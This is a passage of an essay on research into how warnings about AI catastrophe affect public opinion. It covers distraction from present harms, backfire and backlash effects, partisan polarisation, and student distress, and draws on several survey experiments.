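The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about 6% or 7% of the five-point scale's range. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are also above zero, though only one is clearly significant after the correction. If the distraction hypothesis held for individuals, most of these seven estimates should be below zero.

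The exception is the 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which narrowly misses significance after the correction. It did not recur in the third experiment. That experiment's uncorrected p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.29 points, so the true effect there was probably between a fall of 0.18 and a rise of 0.40. A simple average of the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.16 points, less than 2% of the scale's range.

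The two results may differ because the experiments collected ratings differently. In the second experiment, each participant rated at most one statement about each kind of outcome, while in the third everyone rated all the statements in random order. Biased hiring software might seem less serious right after someone has read about the end of humanity. In the third experiment, many people in the control group had also just thought about extinction because they had to rate it, which would shrink any difference between the groups. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it is a reason not to dismiss the fall as chance.

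Even if the fall is real, it may not be the kind of distraction that worries critics. A person can decide that bias is less terrible than extinction and still want the government to deal with bias as much as before.

The impact ratings are also a poor measure of perceived stakes. Participants in the third experiment rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of immediate risks and of benefits. Taken literally, this would mean that a catastrophe for humanity matters about as much as biased software. More likely, the word "significant" was too vague, or people gave high ratings to anything that sounded important.

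Hoes and Gilardi found that people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, even after reading the alarming headlines. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. This claim is more careful than the title of their article, and the data support it well. Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, said publicly after the article appeared that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

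### What five headlines cannot test

Participants read the headlines once and answered straight away. Years of alarming coverage might affect people differently. Participants who wanted to please the researchers also had no reason to report less concern about bias.

A more basic limit is that the study added catastrophe headlines without taking other news away. The control group read nothing, and the other group read five headlines about AI. An editor who puts extinction on the front page has to move another story, and a minister who spends the morning on superintelligence can't spend it on facial recognition. Readers might be able to worry about both kinds of risk and still hear less about one of them.

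A researcher could better test whether extinction stories distract people from present harms by giving everyone five headlines. One group would read five about present harms, and another would read three of these and two about extinction. If the second group ended up less concerned about present harms than the first, that would be the effect of replacing two of the stories. The experiment would not show whether editors actually make this replacement, which would require counting the stories they publish.

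*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention unresolved. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

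Teachers can choose to cover both present harms and catastrophe, which puts them in a better position than editors. The two subjects also overlap. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

### The backfire effect that mostly went away

Richards and colleagues also worry that raising such an emotive subject may backfire. *Nudges in a post-truth world* describes the best-known evidence for such an effect, an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. Participants read mock news articles in which President Bush implied that Saddam Hussein had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Some articles included a correction, citing an official report that had found no such weapons. Conservatives who read the correction believed more strongly that Saddam had possessed the weapons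 than conservatives who didn't.

If this is how people usually respond, a lecture on AI risk could make sceptics more sceptical. But *Processing political misinformation* reports that when Nyhan and Reifler repeated the test in 2006, conservatives who read the correction moved towards the accurate belief instead. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that this was because the war had become less important to conservatives.

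Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, then looked for the effect on a much larger scale. They ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people, testing corrections on 52 issues, many of them chosen because they divide Americans, and found that none of the corrections backfired.

A correction about Iraq has a known right answer, however, and the case for AI catastrophe doesn't. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, used material closer to a lesson, such as videos that argue for a policy and graphs that seem to support one. They tested three subjects:

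- **Gun control.** About ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando in 2016, 2,122 Americans saw graphs suggesting that gun laws work, graphs suggesting that they don't, or nothing.
- **The minimum wage.** Participants watched two videos that argued for a higher minimum wage, two that argued against it, one of each, or two neutral ones.
- **The death penalty.** People who clearly supported or opposed it read two reports on whether it reduces crime. Both reports could agree, or they could point in different directions.

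Guess and Coppock estimated the effects separately for people who initially supported and opposed each policy, and also for moderates on the minimum wage. Of 24 estimates, 23 were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 of them were statistically significant. In the death penalty experiment, seeing two reports in favour of deterrence rather than two against it raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects some of the paper's numbers but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

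The gun control result is especially relevant to AI in late 2026. Participants didn't resist the evidence even days after a massacre, when they should have if people resist evidence mainly on heated subjects. But most of the graphs' effects were too small to distinguish from zero, so the experiment is better evidence against backlash than evidence that people can be persuaded at such a time.

*Correcting vaccine misinformation* could not reproduce a 2017 finding by Pluviano and colleagues that some attempts to correct false beliefs about vaccines backfired. No backfire appeared even where fear was supposed to cause it. The study repeated their experiment with a baseline survey and more questions per belief. It notes that single questions are often unreliable and have contributed to apparent backfire.

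Climate research is less consistent. In *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a message meant to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour seemed to weaken left-wing participants' intentions, although researchers usually expect such messages to backfire with people on the right. Its authors suggest that poor measurement or participants guessing the study's aim could explain this. The message was not a dire warning, so we can learn little about fear from the result.

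Johanna's thesis offers some reassurance about backlash on AI itself. Readers of her most alarming article chose the lowest rating for existential risk far less often than the control group did. If the article had made many sceptics more dismissive of the risk, its readers should have chosen that rating more often.

### Why a lower answer is not yet backlash

Some people lower their estimates of AI risk after hearing about it, including 15% of participants in AI Impacts' main poll and two of the ten self-described experts in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. This would happen even with a text that had no effect. Suppose 1,000 people read such a text and 400 of them can't remember their first answer exactly. About 200 will give a slightly higher number the second time, and about 200 a slightly lower one. A researcher who counted only the lower answers would report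 a backlash among 200 people.

Guess and Coppock define backlash more strictly. For each person, the effect of a message is:

effect = the answer after getting the message − the answer the same person would have given without it

A message arguing that AI is dangerous has caused backlash if it leaves someone less worried than they would have been without it. Nobody can both attend a lecture and miss it, so researchers can't measure this in one person and instead compare the averages of similar groups. If sceptics who hear the lecture end up less worried than sceptics who don't, at least some of them must have reacted against it. If they end up more worried, a few could still have reacted against it while a larger number were persuaded. Experiments can therefore prove that backlash happens but can't rule it out.

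A control group is also necessary because random variation in people's answers can hide a backlash. Suppose a study selects sceptics who gave a P(doom) of 2% in the first survey. Some of them happened to give a lower number than usual that day, so their average might rise to 4% in the next survey even without a lecture. If the average rises to only 3% among those who attended a lecture, the lecture lowered it by one point, even though the attendees' own answers rose from 2% to 3%.

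A wider spread of answers can also be a sign that people reacted differently. A lecture that adds five points to everyone's estimate leaves the spread unchanged, but one that adds fifteen points for half the audience and subtracts five for the other half raises the average by the same amount and widens the spread. If the original standard deviation is 20 points, and sceptics and believers are equally likely to react either way, the new one is √(20² + 10²), or about 22.4.

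That is a small increase for such a large split, and a study with a hundred people per group would probably miss it. Guess and Coppock also warn that a larger spread doesn't prove a split, because it can also occur when some people move further than others in the same direction. In their minimum wage experiment, answers were more spread out among people who watched one particular pair of opposing videos than among those who watched neutral ones. A two-sided lesson on AI might have the same effect if some students are persuaded by one side and others by the other.

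### Parties, arguments and politicians

Groups can polarise without backlash. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021), Americans read either an article by the Republican senator Rand Paul arguing for a flat tax or nothing. In an online sample, reading it raised support by 1.13 points out of seven among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Both groups moved towards the senator's view, but Republicans already liked the idea more, so the gap grew by about 0.6 points.

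Coppock argues more broadly that arguments usually move opposing groups in the same direction by similar, small amounts. He separates arguments from group cues, which tell people where their party or its opponents stand. When Americans learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, Republicans tend to like it more and Democrats less. A cue can therefore push the parties apart even if it contains no argument. *Descriptive norms can "backfire" in hyper-polarized contexts* reports that, during the pandemic, a message about a norm linked to Donald Trump had the opposite of its intended effect, although the first evidence for this was fairly weak (p = 0.027).

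Concern about AI has begun to divide Americans by ideology. In YouGov's 2023 polls, conservatives were about three points more likely than liberals to worry that AI could end humanity. By September 2026 they were about sixteen points less likely. This is polarisation but not backlash, because the gap opened when liberals became more worried, while conservatives' concern stayed the same.

Those polls can't separate the effect of arguments from the effect of political cues. Bernie Sanders, one of the best-known politicians on the American left, proposed a ban on superintelligence that same month. Liberals may have found the warnings convincing, followed a politician they trust, or become more hostile to AI companies for other reasons. In focus groups run by Engagious, AI executives' warnings persuaded liberals more than conservatives, which suggests that the speaker matters. In *Processing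 political misinformation*, people's support for the politician who made a claim also mattered more than who corrected it.

Liberals and conservatives can differ in how concerned they are and still agree on policy. In the same focus groups, they supported much the same policies. But if one party's leaders adopted those policies and the other's attacked them, a class could divide over rules that both groups had recently supported.

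An experiment could show how much of the division comes from politicians. One group would read an anonymous argument for testing AI systems, two others would read the same text signed by either a Democratic or a Republican senator, and a fourth would read nothing. If the views of Democrats and Republicans shifted in the same direction after the anonymous text but moved apart after the signed ones, politicians would be causing the division.

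Such an experiment would need to be large. In Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, the effect on ratings of existential risk was 0.31 on a ten-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.3. Splitting that sample into two equal political groups doubles the margin for the difference between them, to about 0.6. One party could respond twice as strongly as the other and the study would probably not detect it. Their samples are balanced by ideology and their data are public, so anyone can look for larger differences.

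### Distress and the right to know

People can become more concerned about AGI without becoming distressed. Someone whose concern rises from 4 to 7 out of 10 may sleep well and write to a politician, while someone who stays at 9 may have stopped planning for the future. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience about risk, confidence and priorities, so their results don't show whether anyone became distressed. To find out, a researcher would have to ask about anxiety and hopelessness before the lesson and again some weeks later, with a control group.

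Measuring fatalism requires a separate question. A teacher could ask students for the chance of catastrophe if AI companies carry on as they are, and again if governments act. A student who answers 60% and 20% is worried but thinks action would help, while one who answers 60% and 58% has more or less given up. The Harvard survey asked only the first question. Hoes and Gilardi also recorded whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development. If alarming headlines raised fear but reduced signatures, that would be a warning sign of fatalism, although people can decline to sign for many other reasons.

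Studies may underestimate distress because upset participants drop out, as one of Scott Alexander's commenters suspected. If an essay badly upset one reader in twenty and all of them dropped out, a follow-up survey would find no harm. Researchers would have to contact the people who left, or at least check whether the dropout rate was higher among those who read about AI than among those who read about something else.

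Dvd's students despaired about work rather than extinction, which shows how hard it is to find the cause of distress. A lesson on extinction could add to their despair, but so could the lesson on unemployment that critics of extinction talk would presumably prefer.

Even a lesson that upsets people may be worth giving. A doctor who finds a serious illness normally tells the patient, who may want to spend the next few years differently. Students choosing a career or deciding how to vote have a similar interest in knowing that many AI researchers see a real chance of catastrophe. Price notes that risk experts often have to say unwelcome things, and that disliking the message is not a reason to distrust them.

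The comparison with medicine also has limits. A doctor usually has a scan or a blood test, while AI researchers' estimates of the risk run from 0% to 100%. If students have a right to know about the danger, they also have a right to know how much experts disagree about it and what people are doing to reduce it. A patient can also ask not to hear the prognosis. Gowers could put off reading a book he expected to trouble him, but a student in a compulsory class can't avoid the subject unless the teacher announces it beforehand and lets people miss the session.
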